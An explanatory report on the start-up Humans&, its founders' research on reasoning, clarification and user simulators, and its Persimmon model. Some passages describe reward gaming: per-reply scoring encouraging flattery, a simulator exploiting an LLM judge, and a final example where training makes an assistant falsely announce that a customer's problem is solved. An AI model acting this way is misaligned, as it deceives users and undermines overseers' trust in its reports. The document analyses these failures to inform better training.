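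Zelikman told The New York Times that AI could let people do more together, but not through the current approach, which he summed up as "questioning and answering". That kind of training scores each reply immediately, so if a manager asks for help with a harsh email to an employee, a well-written email scores well even if the employee resigns a month later.

This criticism applies to the whole industry and doesn't explain why he left xAI in particular. When introducing the two founders, Landymore mentions Grok's scandals, including the sexual images of women and children it generated in January 2026. That was months after Zelikman left, and neither founder has publicly named any of Grok's scandals as a reason for leaving. Yuchen He has given no public reason.

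### Georges Harik and Noah Goodman

Harik helped build Google's first advertising systems. With Noam Shazeer, who later co-founded Character.AI, he wrote a program that identified a web page's subject from its words so that Google could place a relevant advertisement beside the text. He later started the messaging service imo with his brother Ralph. That experience may be useful because Humans& has compared its planned product to an AI version of an instant messaging app. Harik told The New York Times that "no one really accomplishes anything alone". He and SV Angel led the January financing.

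Goodman is a cognitive scientist who uses probability theory to describe how people think and talk. He has also worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and has not said publicly why he left. *On joining humans&* (2026), by an early employee, lists two of his essays among colleagues' writing. Their titles, *To Build a Better AI, Reverse Its Antisocial Tendencies* and *Interdependence as the objective*, fit the company's aims.

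The photo caption in Metz's article names five founders, but the investor Scale Venture Partners names only Zelikman and Harik. Scale invested before the company had an office, so the other three may have joined later, or Scale may have dealt only with Zelikman and Harik.

### The link to OpenAI

Chowdhry reported that the launch announcement described Humans& as founded by researchers from Google, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. Particle.news instead lists OpenAI and Meta among the places where Humans& found its early hires. Particle.news is probably right. None of the launch reports identifies a founder who came from either company, and the one person known to have come from Meta, Niloofar Mireshghallah, is an employee. The announcement seems to have used "founded by" for the whole early team.

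Yuchen He, one of the founders, may have worked at OpenAI before xAI. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists a Yuchen He among its many authors, but the name is not rare and the launch reports mention only xAI.

### STaR: a model that learns from its own reasoning

By early 2022, researchers had found that language models often answer hard questions better if they write out their reasoning first. Training a model to do this well seemed to require thousands of worked examples, which people would have to write. Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Goodman (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own. (Wu later co-founded xAI and is one of the people listed as investors in Humans&.)

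Suppose the question is where to leave a wet umbrella, and the choices are a bed, an oven, a bookshelf, an umbrella stand and a drawer.

1. The researchers show the model a few questions with written reasoning, followed by the new question. The model writes its own reasoning and picks an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the correct one. If the model chose the umbrella stand, the program keeps the reasoning. If it chose the drawer, the program reveals the right answer and has the model write reasoning that leads to it.
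3. The researchers train the base model to imitate all the reasoning that ended in a right answer. They leave out the hints, so the model practises as if it had found every answer unaided.
4. The improved model goes through the questions again. It now solves some that it missed before, which gives the researchers new reasoning to train on, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using five-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J got 72.5% right after STaR, compared with 60.0% when they trained it to answer without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, got 73.0% when trained without reasoning. Without the hints, GPT-J reached only 68.8% after STaR. On school mathematics problems, STaR raised its score from 5.8% to 10.7%, which is still poor.

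Models since 2024 have solved almost all such school problems, and developers usually train them with the kind of reinforcement learning described in the first section. STaR is a simple, related method that trains only on successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also makes failed ones less likely.

STaR checks only the final answer, so it can keep bad reasoning. On questions with five choices, a model that guesses at random is right a fifth of the time, and STaR would keep the reasoning that came before each correct guess, even if it made no sense.

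The bigger difficulty for Humans& is that STaR, Zelikman's best-known method, needs an answer key, so it works worst on the kind of problem the company has chosen. There is no key, for example, for whether an assistant should tell the rest of a team that one member is ill. *On joining humans&*, by the company's staff, criticizes most training for assuming that a question has one correct answer, which suits mathematics and code but not the disagreements of a group.

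The cycle could still be useful. A model produces examples, a test selects the good ones, and the model trains on them. Humans& needs a test that doesn't depend on an answer key, and its founders had already tried two such tests.

### From answer keys to ordinary text and simulated people

Three of the five founders, Zelikman, Harik and Goodman, worked together on *Quiet-STaR* (2024) with three colleagues before starting the company. They trained a model to write a short hidden thought after each token of ordinary web text, and rewarded the thoughts that helped it predict what came next. After "she put the kettle on the", for example, a helpful thought makes "stove" more probable. The training program tries several thoughts at the same point and makes the more helpful ones more likely.

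They started with Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, and its score on the everyday questions from 36.3% to 47.2%, although they had not trained it on either kind of question. The disadvantage is that the model needs many times the computation, because it writes a dozen hidden tokens for each visible one.

The approach appeals to Humans& because any text can supply the reward. In a conversation, the next text includes the other person's reply, so a model can learn from how people react. But it could become excellent at predicting that a user will get angry without learning to avoid making them angry.

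Goodman's group at Stanford tried something closer to what the company does now. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken, Gerstenberg and Goodman, 2024) assigned three roles to language models. One model received a request and could ask questions about it. A second played the person making the request, with a background and tastes that the first could not see. A third, which could see them, wrote an ideal reply. If someone asked for a dinner recipe, the ideal reply might be a vegetarian dish that takes 20 minutes. The researchers kept the questions that made the first model more likely to produce the ideal reply, trained it on them, and repeated the process.

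After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, the people were simulated, and the replies were compared by an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. A model can learn to question simulated people well and still annoy real ones, who tire of questions and sometimes don't know what they want. Humans& faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it trained Ampersand on simulated people too.

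### The rational speech act model

Goodman's best-known work is on how people understand more than words literally mean. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Michael Frank and Goodman set out the idea that a listener considers why the speaker chose these words over others, and infers what the speaker probably meant.

A blue cup, a blue bowl and a green cup are on a table. Someone who may use only one word asks for one of them by saying "blue". Literally, the word fits both the blue cup and the bowl. But a speaker who wanted the bowl could have said "bowl", which fits only one object. No single word fits only the blue cup, so "blue" is a hint that the speaker wants it.

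To turn this into numbers, the model first describes the speaker, who prefers words that fit few objects:

speaker's probability of choosing a word ∝ (1 ÷ number of objects the word fits)^α

This applies only to words that are true of the object the speaker has in mind, and the probabilities of the words for each object must add up to 1. The number α sets how careful the speaker is. If α = 1 and the speaker means the blue bowl, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 because it fits two objects, and "bowl" has a weight of 1 because it fits only one. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3/2, gives a probability of 1/3 for "blue" and 2/3 for "bowl".

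| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "cup" | "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue bowl | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green cup | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The listener then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

listener's probability of an object ∝ probability of the object before hearing anything × speaker's probability of choosing that word for it

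If the three objects were equally likely at the start, the listener only has to compare the numbers under "blue". They are 1/2 and 1/3, so the probability of the blue cup is

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%

and the blue bowl gets the other 40%. A more careful speaker makes the hint stronger. With α = 4, someone who means the bowl says "blue" only one time in 17, and the listener's confidence in the cup rises to 89%.

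Context can reverse the answer even when the word is the same. If the speaker is holding a pan of soup, the listener might give the bowl a 60% chance and each cup 20% before hearing anything. With α = 1, the blue cup then has a weight of 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10 and the bowl 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20, so the bowl is twice as likely as the blue cup.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, using pictures of three simple shapes. One group bet on which shape a speaker meant by a given word. Another group made the same bets without understanding the word, which measured how likely each shape was beforehand. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the first group's bets, where 1 is a perfect match. The fit is impressive, but some of the pictures left only one possible answer, which any sensible theory would get right.

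The formula also shows when an assistant should ask a question instead of guessing. Suppose fetching the wrong object wastes ten minutes and asking "the cup?" takes one. A listener who is 60% sure would waste four minutes on average by guessing, so it is better to ask. At 89%, guessing would waste about one minute on average, roughly the time it takes to ask. Humans& wants its models to ask for clarification, and they will be tiresome unless they can tell when asking saves time.

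An assistant that remembers what a colleague was working on yesterday can better estimate what they mean today, so it needs to ask fewer questions. In a group, it needs a separate estimate for each person, because "the usual place" may mean a different restaurant to each of them.

Nobody could apply the formula to a real conversation, because it requires a complete list of the things a person might mean and the words they might use. A language model can replace the speaker's half of the formula by estimating what a person would write in a given situation. Persimmon, the company's model of AI users, makes these estimates, and the company's simulated people depend on their accuracy. The formula also assumes that the speaker is trying to be understood, which is a poor assumption about a colleague who is being polite, evasive or sarcastic.

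### The early staff

Several of the roughly 20 people at Humans& in January had spent years on problems that also arise in its later products. Mireshghallah writes in *Why I Joined humans&* that she talked to Zelikman on a Thursday in November 2025, met the other founders over the weekend, and resigned from Meta on the Monday. She was attracted by his view that developers should build models around people's long-term good and their dealings with one another.

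Mireshghallah studies privacy. She writes that most companies want their privacy specialists to draw up fixed rules and train a model to follow them. People, she argues, instead decide what to share by considering the consequences, such as a higher insurance premium, an embarrassed friend or a life saved. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), she and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have kept it to themselves. GPT-4 is an old model, but the problem matters more for an assistant that remembers what each person told it and then speaks to the whole group.

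Alexis Ross, who studies AI tutoring, paused her doctorate at MIT and moved to San Francisco around the start of December 2025. In *Why I joined humans& and some (belated) reflections on pursuing AI research with meaning*, Ross (2026) lists what a personal tutor still needs: a better grasp of what a student believes, simulated students for training and testing at scale, and ways to find groups of students with similar needs. The company released Ampersand Tutor less than a year later.

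*On joining humans&*, an essay by an early employee, suggests measures that could replace a rating after each reply, such as whether people feel good days after using an assistant and whether it helped them reach goals they had stated. It also proposes that AI could guide a discussion as a neutral third party, which is close to what a group-chat assistant might do.

Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist, studies how people and language models work together. She and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks they rated, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. Many people would gladly hand over part of their job, which complicates Peng's contrast between replacing people and working with them.

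The essays seem sincere, but they also serve as recruitment, and two of them call the job a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. They are good evidence of what attracted these researchers but weak evidence of what the company will do. Ross and Mireshghallah did make sacrifices to join, as Ross interrupted her doctorate and Mireshghallah gave up a job at Meta.

No founder had publicly left Humans& by early December 2026, a little over a year after it started. Thinking Machines Lab had lost a co-founder by that age. But some Humans& employees may not stay long. Ross intends to return to academic life, and Mireshghallah joined after accepting a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon University that was due to begin about a year later. She wrote that she fully intended to take it up and would ideally do both jobs.

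## The January 2026 plan: AI that works with groups and remembers them

At its launch, Humans& described both a product and a way of training the model behind it. The product would resemble a messaging app in which AI would take part in conversations among colleagues, friends or communities, and help with jobs such as research. Chowdhry reported that the company wanted an "orchestrator" that coordinates work instead of doing all of it.

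According to SiliconANGLE, citing The New York Times, the models would also handle "other tasks that suit machines" and ask workers for any information they needed.

F4 Fund's profile of the company lists four research areas: long-horizon reinforcement learning, multi-agent reinforcement learning, memory, and understanding of users. Long-horizon training rewards a model for results that come many steps later. SiliconANGLE took this to mean tasks that take a model hours, though a group's project can last months. In multi-agent training, several people or models interact. SiliconANGLE took this to mean AI models working with other AI models, but the term also covers a simulated team of people, which fits the company's aims better.

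### Why a good reply can lead to a bad plan

In an October 2025 podcast interview, Zelikman was already objecting to scoring each reply by itself. According to the summary of No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), he thought this practice encouraged flattery and gave users little reason to trust the model. Felicis, one of the investors, made the same criticism in January.

Suppose six colleagues ask an assistant to plan a two-day retreat. It can propose a plan immediately or first ask whether anyone has trouble travelling. An LLM judge scores the assistant's first reply out of 10. The immediate plan looks complete and gets 7, while the question contains no plan and gets 4. But two of the colleagues can't fly, so the immediate plan fails and the group is left with a result worth 2. Asking the question would have led to a plan worth 9.

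| | Score of the first reply | Value of the final plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Question | 4 | 9 | 13 |

If the model tries each option equally often and the reward covers only the first reply, the average reward is 5.5. The immediate answer scores 1.5 above that average and the question scores 1.5 below it, so reinforcement learning makes the model ask the question less often. If the reward is the total, the average is 11 and the question scores 2 above it, so the same training makes the model ask the question more often.

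Asking isn't always better, though. If everyone could fly, the immediate plan would also be worth 9, for a total of 16 against 13. Call the chance of a hidden problem *p*. Then

expected total for answering at once = 7 + 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 16 − 7*p*

The question brings 13 either way, so asking pays only when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%.

The data in the second column of the table is hard to collect in practice. Zelikman compared collecting data on long relationships between people and AI to studying a disease that progresses slowly. The results are also noisy, because a project can fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If the totals in the example varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer would need about 200 conversations of each kind before the 4-point difference was twice its standard error. The developer would have to wait for these three-month projects to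 finish to learn one thing about one question.

Simulated people can finish a three-month project in minutes, which is presumably why the company later trained Ampersand on them.

### CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for what follows

Researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech had already tried the idea on a small scale. Almost a year before the launch, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, described a way to reward a reply by its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation:

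1. The model writes alternative replies at some point in a conversation.
2. After each one, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. This simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article it wants to end up with.
3. A program scores the resulting conversations and averages the scores for each reply.
4. Training makes the replies with higher averages more likely.

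The score combines the result with the user's experience:

reward of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

An LLM judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1, so the model can't earn its reward just by prolonging the conversation.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model worked with simulated users to recreate 100 online articles and solve 600 coding problems and 200 hard mathematics problems. They compared the version that did best overall with the untrained model, and with the untrained model when it was told to ask questions.

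| | Untrained | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the instructed model. For code, the gain was two more successes in every hundred attempts. The interactivity rating on the article task rose much further, from 62 to 92 out of 100. But an LLM judge gave that rating, and training had rewarded the model for scoring well with an LLM judge on much the same quality.

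One coding conversation closely matches the retreat example. A user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately, but the program also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM asked about the details first. A judge scoring only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the immediate program, even though it was wrong. The new reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to working code later in the simulated conversation.

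The researchers also tested whether the behavior carried over to questions about a passage of text, some ambiguous and some clear. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

That trade is worthwhile only if people are unclear often enough. If half of all requests are ambiguous, about 66% of CollabLLM's questions are about ambiguous requests, above the 43% needed in the retreat example. If only a fifth are ambiguous, the share drops to 32%, below that threshold, and the model would do better to ask less.

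The most persuasive result comes from a study in which Wu and colleagues had 201 paid online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without telling them which. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, or roughly three minutes of a half-hour session. About 57% of its users gave their document one of the top scores, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users.

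This supports the argument against rewarding single replies, but the simulations ran only one to three turns ahead, each person worked alone, and nobody checked later whether a personal statement had got its writer a job. The model was also far weaker than current ones, which may gain less from the same training.

### What an assistant has to remember about a group

One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given it. Zelikman thought developers had invested too little in memory, and memory is a harder problem with several users.

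A model's weights don't change between conversations, so to give it a memory, developers usually add a program that saves notes and puts the relevant ones into the text the model reads next time. In *AIM* (2026), a framework for assistants with several users, a message such as "I am vegetarian" creates a note. If the same person mentions being vegetarian again while looking for a restaurant, the system saves nothing new.

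For a group, each note also needs to record who said something, when, and who was there. Say Omar tells his team on Monday that the budget is $20,000. On Wednesday, with Omar away, Lena from finance cuts it to $15,000. The assistant needs to record both the new figure and the fact that Omar hasn't heard it, because his next suggestion will assume the old one. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on such problems, including changed facts, members with different beliefs, and words that mean different things to different people. It found that the systems discard much of this information when they save a conversation, and concluded that group memory is "far from solved".

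*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) points out that a group assistant has to give everyone a single response, even when members disagree or the facts have changed, and that most existing tests measure only recall. An assistant could remember both of the team's budgets and still plan with the wrong one.

A model that remembers what each person wants also needs a way to decide whose wishes count when they conflict. Suppose six people are choosing a place for a retreat. Five rate a beach house 9 out of 10 and the sixth rates it 1, while all six rate a city hotel 7. The beach house has the higher average, at 7.7, but the hotel is better for the least satisfied person. Anyone who trains a model for groups has to build a choice like this into the reward, and the January plan didn't specify one.

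### When a private remark affects everyone

Suppose the team wants to hold the retreat in the second week of March, but Priya has told the assistant in confidence that she is having surgery that week. Mentioning the surgery would reveal what she said in confidence, but if the assistant ignores it, it would help the group choose a date she can't make.

*AIM* sorts notes into private ones, such as medical information and personal preferences, and shared ones, which a user has marked as shared or which would benefit everyone. A note about Priya's surgery fits both categories because it contains medical information that would benefit everyone, so the categories don't settle whether to share it.

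*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. The system stores every fact with its audience, the set of people allowed to see it, and then applies one condition:

a fact may enter a conversation only if everyone in the conversation belongs to its audience

Only Priya and the assistant's owner are allowed to know about Priya's surgery, so the model isn't given that information when it writes to the group and can't leak it, however cleverly someone questions it. The drawback is that the model may endorse the second week of March because it doesn't know about the surgery.

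A vague hint ("maybe consider another week?") gives away more than one might expect. Assume each of a colleague's five teammates has a 5% chance of a private conflict, so the chance that at least one does is 23%. Assume also that the assistant objects to a date 90% of the time when there is a private conflict and 10% of the time otherwise. After it objects, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a private conflict at

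(0.23 × 0.9) ÷ (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1) ≈ 73%

The colleagues don't know whose conflict it is, but in a team of six they may guess.

A better solution is for the assistant to raise the clash with Priya privately. She was in the group chat, so the rule lets the assistant mention the proposed date in her private conversation, even though it can't mention her surgery in the group's. It can ask whether she wants to object, or whether it may say that one person is unavailable. This takes longer, and if Priya says no, the group decides without the information, but she chooses what to reveal. The approach also fits Mireshghallah's argument for weighing consequences instead of relying on fixed rules.

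Ownership is another difficulty. *Authorization Before Context* gives the assistant an owner who can see everything it has stored. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy test for assistants in group chats, also attaches the assistant to one member and gives it a private memory for that person and a shared one for the group. This suits a personal assistant that someone brings into a chat, but an assistant that belongs to a whole team has no obvious owner. If the employer is the owner, Priya's manager could read about her surgery.

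### Could Google, Microsoft and Slack do the same?

Many companies hold their conversations in software from Google, Microsoft or Slack. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk asked whether they would adopt a start-up's new platform or wait for similar features in tools they already pay for.

Waiting is easier than switching to a new messaging app, which is of little use until a person's colleagues join too. If each member of a six-person team is 80% likely to agree to switch, and they decide independently, the chance that all six agree is 26%.

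The established companies are also interested in groups. In *From One to Many*, Microsoft's chief scientist, Teevan, wrote that AI had so far focused on making individuals productive, sometimes at the expense of the colleagues who have to deal with what it produces. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026) describes an xAI agent that, by October 2026, a whole team could share inside Slack.

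Humans& is not the only company to criticize current models. According to Crowdsourcing Week's *Resolving The AI Human Bottleneck That Now Blocks True Collaboration*, Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that today's best models are designed for autonomy at the expense of collaboration. Axios' *AI bots enter the group chat* (2025) reports that the founders of another start-up, Mixus, were already calling for an entirely new product instead of bots in familiar apps.

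Humans& replies, according to Roko's Basilisk's summary, that a model trained for coordination is fundamentally different from a general model with memory and agent features added. CollabLLM offers some support for this by comparing a trained model with one that was instructed to ask questions, which is like adding a feature to a general model. People finished 15.6% faster with the trained model, and one user complained that the instructed model kept asking the same questions.

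But CollabLLM doesn't show that a developer has to train a model for coordination from the start. Wu and colleagues took a finished general model and changed its behaviour in post-training, which any large AI company can do. Four of the paper's ten authors worked at Microsoft. Google DeepMind is supporting related work. Stanford University (2026) reported in August that two researchers, Goldberg and Wang, had won $100,000 and access to DeepMind's resources for a proposed "Large Coordination Model". The model would predict the next event in a workplace from anonymized records such as calendars and emails, which Humans& didn't have when it launched.

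The company's better defence is that its larger competitors may not want to make the change. CollabLLM asked needless questions almost three times as often as the model it was trained from. A company with a billion users, many of whom just want a recipe or a line of code, has good reason to avoid that, but Humans& can accept it if groups benefit. This advantage would last only until a competitor trained a separate model for group chats.

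### Promises that can be checked

The easiest promise to check is the date. The first product was due in early 2026. Boba, the company's group-chat assistant, came out on 22 October, so even if "early" runs to the end of March, it was almost seven months late. Delays like this are common in software. The other promises need evidence about how the products work:

| Promise | A fair test |
|---|---|
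| AI within a group conversation | Several people can use it together in one chat |
| Questions when information is missing | Real users get better results or finish sooner, with few needless questions |
| Memory | It uses corrected facts and keeps private remarks out of the group |
| Long-term goals | Real groups are better off weeks or months later |
| Coordination through training | The trained model does better than its own base model with added memory and instructions |

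The last test matters most for the company's value, because Google, Microsoft and Slack can cheaply add memory and instructions to their own models. It would need real teams, each using one version for a few months without knowing which.

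## Persimmon, a model that imitates users

Following real teams for months is slow and expensive, so Humans& has built Persimmon to stand in for them. Persimmon is a user simulator (the company calls it a "user model"), meaning a language model trained to write what a person would type to an AI system. Humans& followed the first version with Persimmon Pro and Persimmon Ultra around 20 November 2026.

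A developer can use a simulator to test or train an assistant. *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* describes the obvious training method, which resembles CollabLLM's, except that the simulated user also judges whether the conversation reached its goal. This method is fast and cheap, but the assistant never interacts with a real person during training, so it adapts to any errors in how the simulator imitates people.

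### Why an assistant makes a poor user

The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell an ordinary assistant to play one, with a prompt such as "You are a customer who wants a refund." But post-training has taught the assistant to write complete, polite and well-organised replies, and people asking a chatbot for help mostly don't write like that.

*Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts how two simulated patients respond when a doctor asks what the problem is. The ordinary one reports sharp chest pain lasting 3.3 hours, its severity out of 10, a blood pressure reading, two medicines and a father who died of a heart attack at 62. The researchers' own patient answers, "My chest hurts!" It mentions its father only when the doctor asks about the family, and says only that he had "something with his heart".

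The first patient makes a medical assistant look better than it is. Suppose a diagnosis depends on four facts, and the assistant remembers to ask about each of them 70% of the time. With the talkative patient it gets all four every time. With a patient who answers only what the assistant asks, it gets all four in

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

of conversations. This difference between results with simulated and real users is the simulation gap.

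*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a small model trained to play the user, and measured the same effect in mathematics and coding. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user instead of an ordinary assistant model. UserLM-8b often stated a requirement correctly but in different words, and GPT-4o then failed the task. Real users also reword requirements, and they tend to reveal what they want a little at a time.

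*Flipping the Dialogue* found that better assistants made worse simulated users, presumably because more of the training that makes them helpful has to be undone. Ordinary assistants are also bad at ending a conversation. Even after getting what they need, they tend to thank the other model and ask another question instead of leaving as a person would.

### Training a model on the other half of the conversation

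Developers normally train an assistant to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. The researchers trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's side instead. They started with a base model from Meta's Llama 3 family and used conversations from WildChat, which people contributed in return for free access to ChatGPT. Given a short description of what the user wants and the conversation so far, the model predicts the user's next message. Training penalizes prediction errors in the same way as pretraining, but only on the text the user wrote. If someone answered a long draft with "shorter pls", training makes that reply more likely in that situation. The model also learns when to end a conversation, because the researchers marked where each real user left.

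Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object to training a simulator to match a single correct response, because the same person might reasonably have written something else. They apply this objection both to making the real message more probable and to rewarding the model for writing something similar to it, but I think it is much stronger against the second method.

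Say that half of users answer a draft by asking for a shorter one, 30% complain about its tone, and 20% leave. If the reward is simply whether the simulator's response matches the real one, a simulator that always asks for a shorter draft is right 50% of the time. One that behaves like the real population, varying its responses in the same proportions, matches in only

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of cases. Reinforcement learning would therefore remove the complaints and departures, which are exactly what an assistant needs to experience.

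The probability penalty has the opposite effect. A model that gives the three responses their true probabilities has an average penalty of 1.03. If it puts 90% on the request for a shorter draft and 5% on each of the others, the penalty rises to 1.55. Small errors may still build up, because the model trains on real conversations but later has to continue from its own messages.

Wang and colleagues instead use an LLM judge in a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a written conversation. The judge scores how human the simulator's message seems, and reinforcement learning trains the simulator to raise that score. Any believable response can earn a reward, but the simulator could also learn to exploit the judge, for example by putting a spelling mistake in every message.

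*HumanLM* (2026), from Stanford, starts from the view that imitating someone's style doesn't capture why they respond as they do. Its model first describes the user's likely state, including beliefs and emotions, and then writes the response. Training rewards descriptions that are consistent with what the real person wrote next. For example, the model might write that a customer has already explained the problem twice and no longer expects help, which makes a curt reply more likely than a detailed one.

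The researchers tested Persimmon on public data with 216,000 responses from 26,000 people. Its responses agreed with the real ones 16.3% better, in relative terms, than those of competing methods, according to an LLM judge. In a separate study with 111 participants, its responses were also the closest to what people themselves wrote. These results show that Persimmon imitates users better than competing methods, but the researchers didn't use it to train an assistant and then give that assistant to people.

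A simulator of particular people must work even when it has little information about some of them. New users have no history, and others leave their profiles blank or keep them private. Stanford's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* recommends deleting parts of the profiles during training. A model trained only on complete profiles can come to depend on them and do badly when half of a profile is missing. Training with gaps makes the model rely more on the conversation. This would suit a group assistant, which may have a lot of information about one colleague and very little about another who joined that morning.

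Getting suitable data is probably the hardest part for Humans&. WildChat contains conversations between one person and a chatbot, while the company wants to help groups. Group conversations are mostly private, and it would be fair to ask every member before using one. If six people each have an independent 50% chance of agreeing, all six agree only 1.6% of the time. The groups that do agree may also be unusually relaxed about privacy. Boba, the company's own group-chat assistant, came out only a month before Persimmon Ultra, so it can't have supplied long records of how groups behave.

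### What the Turing test scores mean

Humans& evaluated Persimmon on eight-turn conversations, using what it calls a Multi-User Turing Test. A score of 50% means the company's own judge cannot distinguish the model from a person. Persimmon scored 18% and Persimmon Ultra scored 48%.

The number of trials behind these scores is not public, and it matters a good deal for a result so close to 50%. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error:

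standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of trials)

| Trials | Standard error near 50% | Likely range for a measured 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 38% to 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 45% to 51% |

The range in the last column extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. With 100 trials, Ultra's true score could be 40%, which would mean the judge could still detect some difference. With 1,000 trials, Ultra is very close to indistinguishable, at least to this judge.

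Even 1,000 trials can be worth fewer than they seem. If they come from 50 people with 20 conversations each, and one person's conversations resemble one another with a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as

1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208

independent ones. The standard error is then 3.5 points instead of 1.6.

The improvement between versions is much better supported than the claim to be near 50%. Even with only 100 independent trials per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, and the difference is 30 points, so Persimmon Ultra is almost certainly harder for this judge to detect.

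A score near 50% can also come from a poor judge, since random guessing gives every simulator 50%. The company's judge does better than chance, because it identified the first Persimmon most of the time. But it may have relied on a few obvious signs, such as excessive politeness, that Ultra no longer shows. Adding other judges, including people who know the group being imitated, would address this. The test's format also affects the score. Years ago, people who talked to GPT-4 playing a persona judged it human 54% of the time, but they had no real person to compare it with. Turing's original version, in which the judge questions both, is likely to be harder to pass.

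My main doubt about the test is that it covers only one conversation at a time. A simulator could play the same bored, slightly impatient man in every conversation and still pass, because each conversation could be convincing on its own. An assistant trained on that simulator would learn to deal with only one kind of user.

In Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October 2026, AI-generated respondents led to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people but gave far fewer distinct answers. Such respondents would be good enough for choosing between two designs, but they are less useful for discovering a complaint that only 3% of customers have. An assistant trained without those customers would first encounter that complaint after its release.

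Eight turns is also short compared with the months that Ampersand's simulated people live through. If 1% of a simulator's turns contain something no person would do, it has a 92% chance of getting through eight turns without a slip, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. An eight-turn conversation may not reveal mistakes like forgetting one's own job or holding no grudge after a serious argument.

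### How far simulated users are from real ones

The most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline, such as exchanging a keyboard or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, across all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators.

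The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they were seldom frustrated or unclear. They created what the researchers call an "easy mode", in which agents succeeded more often than with people. The simulated customers also gave more favourable feedback afterwards than people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic, which agrees with *Flipping the Dialogue*.

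The same paper introduced the User-Sim Index, a score for how closely a simulator's behaviour and feedback resemble those of real users. A single score makes 31 simulators easy to rank, but the ranking depends on what the score includes. If an index averaged two scores out of 100, one for realistic messages and one for realistic ratings, a simulator with 80 and 40 would tie with one that had 60 and 60. I would choose the second for training an assistant, because the simulated user often supplies the reward and an overgenerous one rewards bad work. The first is better for testing whether an assistant understands messy writing.

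A gap of this kind matters more when training assistants than when comparing them. If a simulator made every assistant look ten points better, a developer could still use it to pick the best one. But *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that reinforcement learning pushes an assistant to exploit any unrealistic feature of the simulator. If some odd prompt makes the simulated user cooperate, an assistant trained on a large enough scale will find it, whether or not it works on people.

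A shop's assistant could respond to a complaint by going through the options with the customer, or by announcing that the problem is solved and asking the customer to confirm.

| | Simulated customers satisfied | Real customers satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the options | 80% | 75% |
| Announces a solution | 95% | 40% |

Before training, the assistant almost always goes through the options, so the simulator appears accurate to within five points. Training then makes the assistant announce solutions, because simulated customers are too polite to object. Its score with simulated customers rises from 80% to 95%, while the satisfaction of real customers falls from 75% to 40%. The developer's earlier check of the simulator was correct but no longer applies, because the assistant now behaves in a way the check hardly covered. A developer who trains an assistant on simulated users therefore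 has to test it with real ones afterwards, and probably several times during training.

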